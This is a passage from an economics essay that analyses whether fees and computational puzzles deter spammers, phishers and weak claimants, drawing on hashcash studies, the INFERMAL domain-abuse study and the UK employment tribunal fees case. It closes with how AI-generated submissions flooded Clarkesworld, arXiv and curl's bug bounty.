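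The line includes the recipient's address, so a spammer has to solve a new puzzle for every recipient. It also includes the date, so the recipient's program can reject old solutions and needs to store only recent ones.

Fees are a greater burden on the poor, and Back's 1997 announcement presented computation as a fairer alternative that would let people with little money compete with millionaires on equal terms. But a puzzle that took ten seconds on a fast desktop computer of the time could take an hour on a handheld one. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, 2003) reduced this gap with puzzles that depend on how fast a computer can read its memory, which varies less than processor speed. Their puzzle took only about four times as long on a cheap television set-top box as on a powerful workstation.

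### How hard the puzzle must be

For seven years after Back announced hashcash, discussion of it lacked a careful estimate of how much work each email should require. Laurie and Clayton supplied one in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004). The figures here come from their revised version, which corrected an arithmetical error.

The first estimate is for a spammer who buys computers. A $500 machine that lasts a thousand days costs 50 cents a day, electricity adds 25 cents, and an internet connection adds up to 25 cents more, for a total of about $1 a day. Spammers at the time charged advertisers around 0.005 cents per email, so a machine had to send 20,000 emails a day to cover its costs. Since a day has 86,400 seconds, a machine that needs more than about 4.3 seconds of computation per email can't send that many, and the spammer loses money.

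This spammer makes no profit. One who runs 100 machines and wants to earn $100 a day needs another dollar a day from each machine, which means sending 40,000 emails a day per machine. A puzzle that takes only 2.2 seconds per email would put this spammer out of business.

Puzzles would also make spam scarcer, and advertisers might then pay more for it. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email. From newspaper reports, Laurie and Clayton estimated that 0.003 per cent of spam messages led to a sale, or about one in 33,000. At 0.1 cents per email, an advertiser would spend $33 to make each sale. Some could afford that, because a mortgage lead was worth $50, a mobile phone sale was worth about $85, and one company charged $59.95 for fake medicines that cost $2.50 to make. A spammer paid 0.1 cents per email needs to send only 2,000 emails a day from each machine to earn the same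 wage, so the puzzle must take 43 seconds.

Most spammers could hijack other people's computers instead of buying their own, and a hijacked machine could solve puzzles in the background without its owner noticing. Because the spammer would pay for neither the hardware nor the electricity, making the puzzles harder would not make the business unprofitable. The only remaining limit would be how many puzzles the hijacked machines could solve in a day.

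In mid-2004 the world sent about 47 billion spam messages and 25 billion legitimate emails a day. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million machines, which was plausible when a single virus could infect that many. Each machine would have to send 47,000 messages a day to maintain the volume of spam. To reduce spam to 1 per cent of the volume of legitimate mail, the puzzle would have to take 346 seconds per message, which would limit each machine to 250 messages a day.

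| Spammer | Emails per machine per day | Puzzle length |
|---|---|---|
| Buys machines, wants a wage, earns 0.005 cents per email | 40,000 | 2.2 seconds |
| Buys machines, takes no wage, earns 0.005 cents per email | 20,000 | 4.3 seconds |
| Buys machines, wants a wage, earns 0.1 cents per email | 2,000 | 43 seconds |
| Hijacks a million machines, with a target of 1% spam | 250 | 346 seconds |
| Hijacks a million machines, with a target of 0.1% spam | 25 | 58 minutes |

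### Whom else the puzzle would slow down

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists. Laurie and Clayton exempted lists, which made up about 40 per cent of legitimate mail, because nobody could solve a separate puzzle for every subscriber. Sixty is below every limit in the table except the last, so a system that aimed for 0.1 per cent spam would have stopped the average computer from sending its normal mail.

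Differences in machine speed narrow the gap between spammers and honest senders. At 43 seconds per puzzle, a fast machine can send 2,000 emails a day, or 33 times the average. Spammers would buy fast machines, but most people would use the ones they already had. If those are four times slower, they can send only 500 a day, about eight times the average. At 346 seconds per puzzle, the limit is about four times the average. Laurie and Clayton did not reduce that figure for slower machines, because hijacked machines would be a mixture of fast and slow.

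A margin of four would be enough if everyone sent about the same amount of mail. To check whether they did, Laurie and Clayton counted the emails that about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider sent on one weekday, excluding customers whose machines a virus or spammer was using. They found that 93.5 per cent of senders sent fewer than 60 emails, but a few sent far more. With the 43-second puzzle, 0.62 per cent of customers could not have sent all their mail, and with the 346-second puzzle, 1.56 per cent could not have. Some of these customers were running mailing lists and might have been exempt. Others were probably businesses whose systems sent receipts and confirmations.

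These daily figures assume that a computer can solve puzzles around the clock. Spammers' machines would, but many people at the time switched on a computer, wrote their emails and switched it off again. At 346 seconds per puzzle, a machine solves about ten an hour. Counted by the hour, the longer puzzle would have delayed 13 per cent of users and the shorter one 5 per cent. Someone who wrote 20 emails in an hour would have had to leave the computer on for nearly two hours to send them.

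Laurie and Clayton concluded that nobody could deploy a system in which every email carried a puzzle. Even if delaying one user in eight were acceptable in return for getting rid of nearly all spam, the 346-second figure depends on the assumption that spammers have a million hijacked machines. With three million, the puzzle would have to take 17 minutes, and spammers could acquire more machines much faster than honest users could buy better ones.

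### What Storm's response rate changes

Laurie and Clayton's response rate of 0.003 per cent means 30 sales per million messages, about 375 times Storm's rate of one sale per 12.5 million. They could not have known Storm's rate in 2004, but it greatly weakens the part of their argument about bought computers.

A spammer who earns $7.81 per million messages and pays $1 a day for a machine must send 128,000 messages a day from it to break even. A puzzle that takes 0.7 seconds to solve for each message would keep the machine below that number, and hardly any honest sender would notice the delay. An old computer that is four times slower could still send more than 500 times the average amount of mail.

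The two rates measure different things, however. Storm's counts every message sent, including those that filters blocked, and filtering had advanced since the newspaper reports of 2002 and 2003. Other spam probably earned more than Storm's did. If some advertisers paid nearly $80 per million messages for delivery, they must have expected to earn at least that much. Stopping a spammer who receives $80 per million takes a puzzle of about seven seconds, which is still far less than 43 seconds. Spammers who had to pay for each message would also drop the least promising addresses and products, which would raise their average earnings per message.

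The calculation for hijacked machines does not use a response rate, so none of this affects it. With a 0.7-second puzzle, a hijacked computer could send 128,000 messages a day, although it needs to send only 47,000 to maintain the volume of 2004. The puzzle would not reduce spam until it took more than 1.8 seconds, and reaching the 1 per cent target would require a 346-second puzzle. Storm ran on hijacked machines, so the puzzle that would have bankrupted an ordinary business with the same revenue would not have slowed it. Storm could also easily replace lost machines. Kanich and colleagues estimate that its own emails could recruit between 3,500 and 8,500 new computers a day.

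Puzzles could still have driven some botnet operators out of pharmacy spam by making it less profitable than other uses of their machines. If a 346-second puzzle held each machine to 250 messages a day, a million machines with Storm's response rate would bring in about $1,950 a day in total, or a fifth of a cent each. The operators might earn more by renting the machines out for something else, such as flooding a website with traffic. Some would then have given up pharmacy spam well before the puzzle reached 346 seconds, while others would have kept sending whatever spam paid best. In *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Clayton (2018) similarly argues that puzzles stop only spam with a low profit margin.

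### Easier puzzles for senders with a good record

If the same puzzle can't stop spammers without obstructing honest people, the system could give each group a different puzzle. Back had already objected that Laurie and Clayton left out schemes that require a puzzle only for a first contact between strangers. Laurie (2004) replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* that such schemes might change the calculation but would bring many complications.

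*Proof of Work can Work* (Liu and Camp, 2006) proposed a scheme of this kind. It used sender reputation, the record that commercial spam filters already kept of how each internet address had behaved. Liu and Camp started from a security company's finding that about 30 per cent of email came from addresses it had not seen before, and that more than 95 per cent of this mail was malicious. In the simpler of their two designs, an unknown sender must solve a 350-second puzzle for each of the first 14 emails. If a filter flags none of them as spam, the puzzle drops to 10 seconds. Whenever the filter flags an email, the sender returns to 350-second puzzles for the next 14.

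Liu and Camp simulated this with a filter that catches 99 per cent of spam and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate mail. Spammers needed an average of 349 seconds per email, while honest senders needed 52. An honest sender's computer could therefore send about 1,660 emails a day, compared with 250 if everyone had to solve the hard puzzle.

The result depends on the filter, and a short formula shows how. A sender gets the easy puzzle only if the filter flagged none of the previous 14 emails. If it flags each email with probability *q*, independently of the others, the average time per email is

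10 + 340 × (1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁴) seconds.

| Share of a sender's emails that the filter flags | Average time per email | Emails per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55 seconds | 1,600 |
| 5% | 184 seconds | 470 |
| 10% | 272 seconds | 320 |
| 20% | 335 seconds | 260 |
| 99% | 350 seconds | 250 |

The first and last rows come close to Liu and Camp's simulation. The rows between them show that a filter that caught only one spam message in five would still make spammers do almost as much work as one that caught nearly all of them. False alarms do much more damage than missed spam. An honest sender whose emails the filter mistook for spam 5 per cent of the time would need more than three minutes for each email.

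In practice a filter's mistakes are correlated. Storm's software varied the wording of each message to get past filters, and a spammer who finds a template that works can use it many times. If the filter flagged only 1 per cent of a campaign's messages, the spammer would get the same easy puzzles as an honest sender. A small company whose newsletter resembled spam, however, might stay on hard puzzles permanently.

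Spammers could also seek out hijacked computers whose owners had earned a good record. John Levine, an email specialist, argued on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, that spammers held large numbers of machines in reserve and would look up their reputations to decide which to use. They already switched machines when the ones they were using appeared on a blacklist, a shared list of addresses known for spam.

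How much spam this would let through depends on how quickly the reputation system reacts. If it flagged the first bad message at once, each machine could send only about one email at the easy puzzle setting. The blacklist that Kanich and colleagues checked took a median of an hour and a half to add the Storm machines it did not already list. In that time, a computer solving 10-second puzzles could send 540 messages. A million such machines would send 540 million, which is about 1 per cent of the daily spam volume in 2004 but twice the target the hard puzzle was meant to enforce. Once those machines were listed, the spammers would need new ones with clean records.

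Much of the burden would fall on the owners of the hijacked computers. Even after an owner removed the malicious software, the computer would still have to spend 82 minutes solving fourteen 350-second puzzles. Levine expected so many complaints that internet providers would give in. A reader answered that most people send mail through their provider's server, so the provider would handle the puzzles. But the provider would then have to tell its customers' own messages from those that spammers sent through the customers' computers, which is the problem the puzzles were supposed to solve.

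An honest newcomer would face the same 82 minutes before getting the easy puzzle. If the security company's figures are right, newcomers' legitimate mail was at most 1.5 per cent of all email, so the scheme would have wrongly excluded little mail overall.

A more basic difficulty is that a filter accurate enough to run the scheme would stop most spam without it. In 2004, deleting everything flagged by a filter that caught 99 per cent of spam would have reduced the spam that reached people to about 2 per cent of the volume of legitimate mail, close to the target of 1 per cent. Puzzles would still have reduced the number of messages that networks carry. They would also have made false alarms less serious, because an honest sender would have needed about 82 minutes of computing time for the next 14 emails but would not have lost a message. But these gains would have required everyone to change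 their email software.

According to Clayton, nobody ever built the scheme because it was more complicated than an email that carries its own proof. In a later article, *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), Liu added that the calculations assume everyone adopts puzzles at once. Until most senders have adopted them, recipients who require a puzzle lose a lot of wanted mail, but if recipients don't require one, senders have no reason to solve it. Microsoft was large enough to start adoption, and its Penny Black project used a central server to issue a ticket for each email. But the server might have let Microsoft see who was writing to whom, and Liu doubted that Microsoft's competitors would accept that.

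### What contained spam instead

Filters spread without this coordination problem because each provider could install one and its customers benefited immediately. In independent tests in 2003, a year before Laurie and Clayton published their calculation, the best commercial filters let through 6 spam messages for every 100 legitimate ones. About 130 spam messages were arriving for every 100 legitimate ones, so these filters removed about 95 per cent of spam.

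In the participation rule, a filter reduces *p*, the chance that a message succeeds. A filter that stops 95 per cent of spam cuts the spammer's expected revenue by the same proportion, while an honest message remains almost certain to arrive. A puzzle, by contrast, adds the same cost *f* to spam and honest messages.

Sender reputation made hijacked machines less useful to spammers. Of the 40,864 Storm computers that reported on their deliveries to Kanich and colleagues, 81 per cent appeared on the blacklist at some point, most of them before the researchers saw them receive any instructions to send spam. Some mail systems blocked nearly everything from a listed machine, but thousands of small ones seemed to have no effective protection.

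Neither filters nor blacklists made spammers stop. Spammers responded to filters by sending more messages, because each additional one cost so little, and they turned to hijacked computers partly because blacklists had made their own machines useless. Rao and Reiley note that the cost of spam would be much higher if companies had not invested in protection. They also caution that proposals for ending spam tend to underestimate how well spammers adapt.

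Spammers found payment processing harder to replace than computers. A shop advertised through spam needs a bank to process its customers' card payments. Several of the Storm researchers later bought from such shops and found that a handful of banks handled nearly all the sales. Brand owners and card networks then pressed those banks to close the shops' accounts. A shop can register a new web address in minutes, but finding another bank willing to serve it takes much longer. This pressure also affects only people who sell through spam, whereas a charge on every email would burden honest senders too.

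### Why nobody introduced postage in money

The idea of charging money for email predates the puzzles. In a 2026 discussion on an internet history mailing list, one participant recalled trying to write "stamps" into the email standards of the 1970s. Levine (2026) replied in *History of the Economics of the Internet?* that electronic postage was a superficially appealing bad idea that kept coming back.

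The size of the fee was not necessarily the problem. Storm's revenue suggests that a thousandth of a cent per email would have been enough to stop some spam, and this would have cost honest senders worldwide only about $91 million a year. At one cent per email, they would have paid $91 billion a year, according to Laurie and Clayton's conference slides.

Such a charge is hard to collect. Mail providers exchange messages without billing each other. To charge a thousandth of a cent, they would have to record billions of payments a day, settle them across borders and handle disputes, which could easily cost more than the postage brought in. Schemes that return the money unless the recipient objects need the same accounts. A larger charge would be more practical to collect, but it would fall on welcome mail as well. At one cent per message, a volunteer who runs a discussion list with 10,000 members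 would owe $100 for every post. Postage would also have the same adoption problem as puzzles, because nobody has a reason to buy stamps until recipients refuse mail without them.

Hijacked computers would also be a problem for postage paid in money. Owners probably wouldn't notice their computers solving puzzles in the background, but they would certainly notice a bill for stolen postage. At one cent per email, a machine sending 47,000 spam messages in a day would run up a charge of $470. Somebody would then have to decide whether the owner, the provider or the recipients should bear the loss. To limit such losses, the provider would have to detect and block unusual sending, and a provider that can do this can stop much of the spam without postage.

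Postage would also be least likely to deter the most harmful messages. Levine notes that spam now comes mixed with malware and phishing, in which criminals pose as a bank or other trusted organisation to steal passwords and money. Suppose one phishing message in a million leads to a theft of $1,000. The thief would keep sending at any charge below a tenth of a cent per message, which is 100 times the charge that would have made Storm's pharmacy advertisements unprofitable.

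## Do fees turn away wrongdoers, or people with little money?

A phishing email usually sends its victims to a copy of a bank's or delivery company's website. Many phishers buy a domain name for the copy, such as usps.bar. Sellers shut these names down quickly, so phishers have to keep buying new ones. Because they pay a small fee for each attempt, domain sales are a good place to see whether a price deters wrongdoers. Britain's employment tribunals, which hear workers' complaints against employers, are a better place to see whether a fee wrongly excludes people. From 2013 to 2017, the government charged workers up to £1,200 to bring a claim.

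### What phishers look for in a seller

Companies called registries run domain endings such as .com and .top, and retailers called registrars sell names under them at varying prices. Phishers buy far more names from some registrars, and under some endings, than others. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, funded a study to find out why.

Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), in *INFERMAL*, began with 534,000 web addresses that three phishing blocklists had reported between August 2023 and January 2024. These addresses used 108,000 domain names, some of which belonged to honest owners whose websites criminals had hacked. To isolate names that phishers had bought themselves, the researchers kept only those that were at most 90 days old when blocklisted and that a registrar or registry then shut down within a month. They had seller data for 14,474 of these names, from 31 registrars.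 For comparison, they sampled about 15,400 legitimate names registered in the same period.

They recorded 73 features of the registrars and domain endings, including prices, discounts, payment methods, free extras, checks on customers and how long phishing sites stayed up. They collected some of these by going through the purchase process. When they tried to buy the domain name "facebook-login-page", only two registrars refused. One registrar's software recommended a version of the name for "a secure and official login page".

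The phishing domain names cost $4.71 on average and the legitimate ones $8.62, according to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025). Nearly half of the phishing names cost $2 or less. But cheap sellers differ from expensive ones in other ways, so Nosyk and colleagues used two regressions to estimate how each feature relates to phishing when the others stay the same. The first models the number of phishing names at each of 1,066 combinations of registrar and domain ending. The second estimates the odds that an individual name is for phishing rather than legitimate use.

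| Feature | Number of phishing names | Odds that a name is for phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Price $1 lower | +6.6% | No clear difference |
| Discount $1 larger | +49% | +1.3% |
| Automated registration or account creation | +401% | No clear difference |
| Free web hosting | +88% | No clear difference |
| Accepts cryptocurrency | +30% | No clear difference |
| Checks email or phone before purchase | –70% | No clear difference |
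| Restricts who may register | –63% | –19% |
| Free security certificate | –81% | No clear difference |

The study's full results treat price and discount as separate variables. Each dollar of discount is associated with 49 per cent more phishing names, but a dollar off the ordinary price is associated with only 6.6 per cent more. The abstract gives the 49 per cent as the increase for each dollar off the registration fee, which overstates how sensitive phishers are to price. Nosyk's later article for the Internet Society, *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse*, gives both figures correctly. A buyer saves the same dollar either way, so the two figures should be similar if phishers cared only about the saving. Discounts probably go together with something else that attracts phishers, such as a registrar set up to sell in volume.

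The first regression also does not account for how many names each registrar sells in total. A cheap registrar may have more phishers simply because it has more customers. The second regression avoids this problem by comparing phishing names with legitimate ones, and most of the differences disappear. An extra dollar on the price reduces the odds that a name is for phishing by about 1 per cent at most, and possibly not at all. In these data, a higher price appears to deter honest buyers about as much as phishers.

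None of these figures measures what would happen if a seller changed its terms. For example, phishers have no obvious reason to avoid free security certificates, so the 81 per cent probably reflects some other difference between the registrars that offer them and those that don't. The data also record what a registrar offered, not what each buyer used.

The same caution applies to the largest figure in the table. Automated registration lets a program order names without anyone filling in a form, which is useful to a phisher who needs hundreds of them. Registrars that allow it had about five times as many phishing names, other things equal. *INFERMAL*, Tajalizadehkhoob's slide presentation of the study for ICANN, notes that the figure would change if the regression included different factors.

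Restrictions have the best evidence behind them because both regressions show that phishers avoid them more than honest buyers do. They include requiring buyers to live in a certain country, show identification or belong to a profession. The regressions can't establish ICANN's claim that such measures did not appear to deter legitimate customers, because many honest buyers may also have gone elsewhere. Enforcement matters too. Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both require identity checks, but .dk has little abuse and .cn is among the most abused domain endings.

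### Does phishing fall, or move to a cheaper seller?

If the 6.6 per cent figure held over a wide range, a seller charging $10 more than another would have about half as many phishing names. But the regression would give the same result if every phisher simply moved from expensive sellers to cheap ones. It therefore measures which sellers phishers choose, and can't be used to estimate how much phishing there would be if all sellers raised their prices.

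Past cases suggest that when cheap or free domain names disappear, much of the abuse moves elsewhere. The registry for .cn once raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and began demanding more paperwork. Spammers moved to other domain endings, according to a 2011 study by He Liu and colleagues that Nosyk and colleagues summarise. Because the two changes came together, the price may not have been the main reason. A registry called Freenom used to give away names under five country endings and at one point accounted for 28 per cent of malicious registrations. It no longer runs those endings, but phishing has continued to grow. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) counted nearly two million reported attacks in the year to April 2025, over 180 per cent more than in 2021. Phishing might have grown even faster if the free names had remained available.

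Phishers can also switch registrars quickly. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) reports that malicious registrations at NameSilo, the registrar with the most in 2025, rose by 20 per cent, from about 83,000 in the year to April 2024 to 100,000 in the year to April 2025. At another registrar, Key-Systems, they rose from about 12,000 to 76,000. If every registrar charged more, phishers could still break into other people's websites or use free services. One fake AT&T login page ran on a free website builder and needed no domain name of its own.

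A phisher can also afford to pay more than the average price of $4.71. Nosyk and colleagues cite FBI figures of over 300,000 phishing complaints in a year and losses above $160 million, or roughly $530 per complaint, which would buy more than 110 domain names. The site doesn't need to stay up for long, either. In the study, phishing names lasted about an hour on average after a blocklist reported them, and faster removal made almost no difference to where phishers bought names.

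Some domain names in the sample cost far more than the average, such as usps.bar at $69 and support-fb.sh at $59.99. Nosyk and colleagues suspect that phishers with a supply of stolen credit cards don't worry much about cost. If so, raising the price would mainly increase the cardholders' losses.

### Small gains and large gains

Suppose every registrar raised the price of a name from $2 to $10, and that all buyers used their own money.

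| Buyer | Most the buyer would pay per name | Response at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Spammer advertising fake pills | $4 | Leaves |
| Student with a personal website | $8 | Leaves |
| Phisher who takes $530 from one victim for every ten names | $53 | Stays |
| Bakery | $100 | Stays |

The spammer may be running a large business, but the fee applies to every name. If 10,000 names each earn $4 before the cost of registration, the spammer would make $20,000 at the old price of $2 and lose $60,000 at $10. A fee can stop bulk wrongdoing with thin margins, like Storm's pharmacy spam, when the gain from each act is smaller than what most honest people would pay.

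The phisher also works in bulk but earns more per name. Only a price above $53 would deter the phisher, and the student would stop buying at a much lower price. Deterrence depends on the gain from each act, regardless of how many acts there are. When that gain is large, raising the fee increases wrongdoers' share of those who remain, as with the malicious flaw reports.

Phishers' preference for $2 names is consistent with this. Someone willing to pay $53 would still rather pay $2, so the preference isn't evidence that a higher price would make phishing unprofitable. Identity checks and limits on automation place a greater burden on people who register many names. A bakery passes an identity check once, while a phisher with a thousand names has to pass it many times or find a way to reuse one identity. But these measures can also fail, since phishers can steal identities as well as credit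 cards.

### What happened when British tribunals charged fees

Workers could bring a claim to an employment tribunal for free until July 29, 2013, when the government introduced one fee for filing a claim and another for a hearing. Together, the fees came to £390 for simpler "type A" claims, such as unpaid wages, and £1,200 for "type B" claims, such as unfair dismissal or discrimination. The government wanted users to pay part of the tribunals' costs, and it hoped the fees would also encourage settlements and screen out weak claims.

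The official figures come from the Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* (2017).

| | Year to June 2013 | Year to September 2014 | Year to September 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims brought by one person | 53,844 | 18,480 (–66%) | 17,123 (–68%) |
| All cases, counting each group as one | 59,691 | 20,220 (–66%) | 18,940 (–68%) |
| All claims, counting each person in a group | 195,570 | 43,951 (–78%) | 74,979 (–62%) |

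The first row is the best guide to the effect of the fees, because people in large groups usually paid less each and a single dispute could add thousands of claims to the last row.

Two other changes reduced claims in this period. The economy was improving, and the ministry estimated that this alone would have cut individual claims by about 8 per cent. In April 2014 the conciliation service Acas also began a free scheme for settling disputes early, and from May anyone planning to bring a claim had to contact Acas first, with some exceptions. But most of the fall came before the scheme began. Individual claims fell by 64 per cent between the last quarter of 2012 and the last quarter of 2013, from 13,933 to 4,969, so the fees must account for most of the drop.

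### Did the weak claims disappear?

If the fees had screened out weak claims, we would expect a larger share of the remaining claims to succeed. Before the fees, between 15 and 16 per cent of claims succeeded, about 21 per cent failed, and claimants settled or withdrew the rest. In every quarter after the fees took effect, only 11.6 to 13.7 per cent succeeded.

Multiplying these shares by the number of individual claims gives a rough idea of which ones disappeared. The table compares claims filed from October 2012 to June 2013 with those filed in the same months a year later.

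| Outcome | Before fees | After fees | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | about 6,290 | about 1,710 | –73% |
| Unsuccessful | about 8,400 | about 3,730 | –56% |
| Settled or withdrawn | about 25,720 | about 8,860 | –66% |

Successful claims fell proportionally more than unsuccessful ones. The fees seem to have removed about as many claims that would have won as claims that would have lost, roughly 4,600 of each. The true result may be somewhat less bad, because tribunals had to dismiss a claim if the worker did not pay the hearing fee. If the ministry counted those dismissals as unsuccessful claims, some good claims were wrongly counted as failures. Early conciliation can't explain much of the change, because the success rate had already dropped to 12 per cent among claims filed in late 2013. The government accepted in court that there was no basis for concluding that only stronger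 cases were going ahead.

The participation rule shows why a fee can deter strong claims. A worker who won could usually ask the tribunal to make the employer refund the fee, but many employers did not pay. Research from just before the fees were introduced found that even after enforcement action, 49 per cent of successful claimants received all their money, 16 per cent received part of it and 35 per cent received nothing. If partial payments averaged half the award, each £1 awarded was worth about 57p on average.

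A flat fee favours large claims over small ones, regardless of how likely they are to succeed. Suppose a worker is owed £400 in wages and has an 80 per cent chance of winning. The award and the refunded fee come to £790, which is worth about £360 after allowing for the chance of losing or not being paid. That is less than the £390 fee, so the claim isn't worth bringing. Another worker has only a 10 per cent chance of winning a £30,000 discrimination claim. Calculated the same way, that claim is worth about £1,780, which is well above the £1,200 fee.

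The claims that remained fit this pattern. In the first year, type A complaints, which tend to be smaller, fell by 69 per cent and type B complaints by 61 per cent. The share of successful race discrimination claims that led to awards below £3,000 fell from 34 per cent before the fees to 8 per cent by 2015–16, and the median award rose from £4,831 to £13,760.

Tribunals also had few users who file in bulk and gain little from each filing, the kind a fee deters effectively. Most people bring a claim because of something that happened to them at work, and they rarely bring a second. The fee was charged to the person complaining of wrongdoing, and it could protect the person accused. Some observers told the ministry that employers were delaying negotiations to see whether the worker would pay the fee.

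### The government's defence

The Ministry of Justice concluded in January 2017 that the fees had broadly met their aims. They were raising about £9 million a year, as planned. Before the fees, about 78,000 disputes a year had gone to Acas or a tribunal, while Acas alone now received 92,000. In a survey, almost half of the people who had tried early conciliation said that they had settled or that Acas had helped them decide not to claim. The ministry accepted that fees had discouraged claims but found no conclusive evidence that they had prevented anyone from claiming.

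The ministry's own records weaken the point about conciliation, because they show formal settlements in 15 per cent of disputes, about half the share in the survey. By that count, around 53,000 of the 83,000 disputes that reached Acas in 2014–15 ended with neither a settlement nor a tribunal claim. Many of the workers involved may have had weak cases or lost interest. But the ministry estimated that 3,000 to 8,000 people a year gave up, saying they could not afford the fee. It suggested that some of them might have been able to pay by cutting non-essential spending, or might not have known they could apply for a waiver.

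The government had expected fees, including those it waived, to cover about a third of the tribunals' costs, but they covered only 17 to 19 per cent. Far more people stayed away than it had predicted.

### The Supreme Court's judgment

The trade union Unison challenged the fees in court and lost in the Court of Appeal in 2015. The judges weren't convinced that the fall in claims was even partly due to people being unable to pay, since everyone who stayed away might have been able to afford the fee but chosen to spend the money on something else.

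In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) (Appellant) v Lord Chancellor (Respondent)* (2017), seven judges unanimously disagreed and struck down the fees. No worker had testified to being unable to pay, but the court held that a real risk of preventing access to justice was enough. Employees seldom have a choice about whether they need a tribunal. The court reasoned that when claims fall this sharply and stay down, a significant number of people must have found the fees unaffordable.

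The judges also rejected the government's view of what people can afford, holding that a fee is unaffordable if a family on a low or middle income can pay it only by giving up an acceptable standard of living. One example was a single mother with one child who earned £27,264 a year as a university secretary. Even with a partial waiver, an unfair dismissal claim would cost her £720. The government argued that she could save this by spending nothing on items such as clothing and social activities. That would take three and a half months, longer than the usual three-month deadline for filing a claim, although the hearing fee is due later.

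The court's second argument did not depend on income. A fee can stop a worker who could easily pay it from bringing a claim, if paying makes no sense. The court gave the example of spending £390 to pursue £500, which no sensible person would do unless they were almost certain of winning and of receiving the money. Claims for rest breaks or a written statement of employment terms might bring in no money at all. For these workers, *v* in the participation rule is small or zero, however strong the case.

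The court also found that the government had ignored the social value of claims. Officials had treated tribunals as a service that benefits mainly the people who use it. But a ruling on equal pay can settle the law for thousands of other workers, and employers are more likely to respect employment rights if they know that workers can enforce them. A worker deciding whether to pay £1,200 has no reason to consider those benefits to other people.

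The government also had not shown that lower fees would raise less money, since more people might have paid them. The higher type B fee was unlawful discrimination too, because women brought a higher proportion of those claims and the fee had no connection with the strength of a case. The government stopped charging at once and promised refunds, which ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups, reported at about £30–35 million. Claims began to rise again within months.

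### What waivers and discounts can repair

Two workers might have identical unfair dismissal claims, each with a 60 per cent chance of winning £3,000. With the fee refund, and allowing for employers who don't pay, each claim is worth about £1,440, slightly more than the £1,200 fee. But there is a 61 per cent chance of paying the fee and getting nothing back. A worker with £20,000 in savings can take that risk, while one with £1,500 probably can't. People's willingness to pay therefore depends on how large a loss they can bear as well as on the merit of their case. A fee is especially bad at separating merit from ability to bear a loss when it is charged to dismissed workers, because their income has just stopped.

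A waiver can fix this for the second worker if it reaches the right people. The government expected at least 77 per cent of claimants to qualify for a full or partial waiver, based on who was claiming before the fees. In the first months, only 15 per cent received one. Anyone with £3,000 in savings had to pay in full regardless of income, and a redundancy payment could push a worker over that limit. The Ministry of Justice also found that many people had not heard of the scheme or struggled with the forms. The ministry relaunched it with simpler forms in October 2015, and the share receiving help reached 29 per cent by early 2016. The government could also waive fees in exceptional circumstances, but did so only 31 times in a year with more than 86,000 claims.

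An income-based waiver doesn't help the better-paid worker who is owed £400. The fee has to depend on the size of the claim to help that worker, as it does for small claims in the ordinary civil courts. A 10 per cent fee would be £40 on the £400 claim and £3,000 on the £30,000 one, which would make the strong small claim worthwhile again and discourage the weak large one. A parliamentary committee proposed linking fees to the amount claimed, with no fee below a certain level, but the ministry refused. Claims for something other than money would still need a low fee or none.

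Any fee reduction also gives people a reason to pretend they qualify. The tribunals guarded against this by checking income and savings, which is partly why eligible people missed out. Domain registrars often check much less. In the INFERMAL sample, 4,423 phishing names came with a discount valid for only one name, and two registrars limited such offers to new customers. ICANN reports that phishers got around limits like these by using software to open many accounts. Fines for false claims, like the US patent office's, are little use against a phisher using a stolen name and credit card.

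Registrars usually discount the first year of a domain name and charge the full price for renewal, which may help explain why introductory discounts appeal more to phishers than to honest buyers. Suppose a name costs $2 in the first year and $12 in each of the next four. A bakery that keeps it for five years pays $50. A phisher pays only $2 because, unlike a patent owner, the phisher abandons the name within days, before any renewal fee is due. If the registrar instead charged $30 in the first year and $5 a year after that, the bakery would still pay $50, but the phisher would pay $30 for every name, and so would a student who wanted to try out a personal website for a year.

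## What happens to submission systems when AI does the work?

Domain registrars and employment tribunals set their prices deliberately. Most magazines, journals and open-source software projects charge nothing for a submission, so they had little besides the effort of writing to limit how many they received, and AI removed much of that effort.

### Stories and preprints

The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* pays 12 cents a word, or $480 for a 4,000-word story, and anyone can submit for free. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began sending in stories that had taken them minutes to generate, often after reading online advice about making easy money. By February 20, 2023, the magazine had received 700 human-written stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, and its editor, Neil Clarke, stopped accepting submissions. The machine-written stories were bad and had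 almost no chance of being accepted, but they cost almost nothing to produce, and someone at the magazine had to open each one. *Clarkesworld* reopened in March without a fee because Clarke worried that barriers would keep out new and international writers, whom short fiction depends on.

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, responded by relying on other people's judgement. In October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. Such papers need no new experiments, so AI can write them quickly, and hundreds were arriving every month. In January 2026 arXiv also stopped treating a university email address as enough to let a first-time author post. Most newcomers now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author. Neither rule costs authors money, but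 the first shifts the checking to journals and conferences, and the second may exclude good researchers who don't know anyone to ask.

Restricting who can post seems to hold down the number of papers. Fourie compares economics papers on arXiv with the working papers of the National Bureau of Economic Research, which come only from its affiliated economists and their co-authors. In the year to June 2026, the number of economics papers on arXiv increased by about 32 per cent, while the number of bureau working papers hardly changed. These counts don't show how many good papers the bureau's restriction keeps out.

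### Flaw reports without a prize

The curl project is a real counterpart to the imaginary company that paid for flaw reports. It makes free software for transferring data, which has many billions of installations. In April 2019, the project began paying for reports of confirmed security flaws through a reporting service called HackerOne. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that a team of seven experienced maintainers was assessing three or four incoming reports each week.

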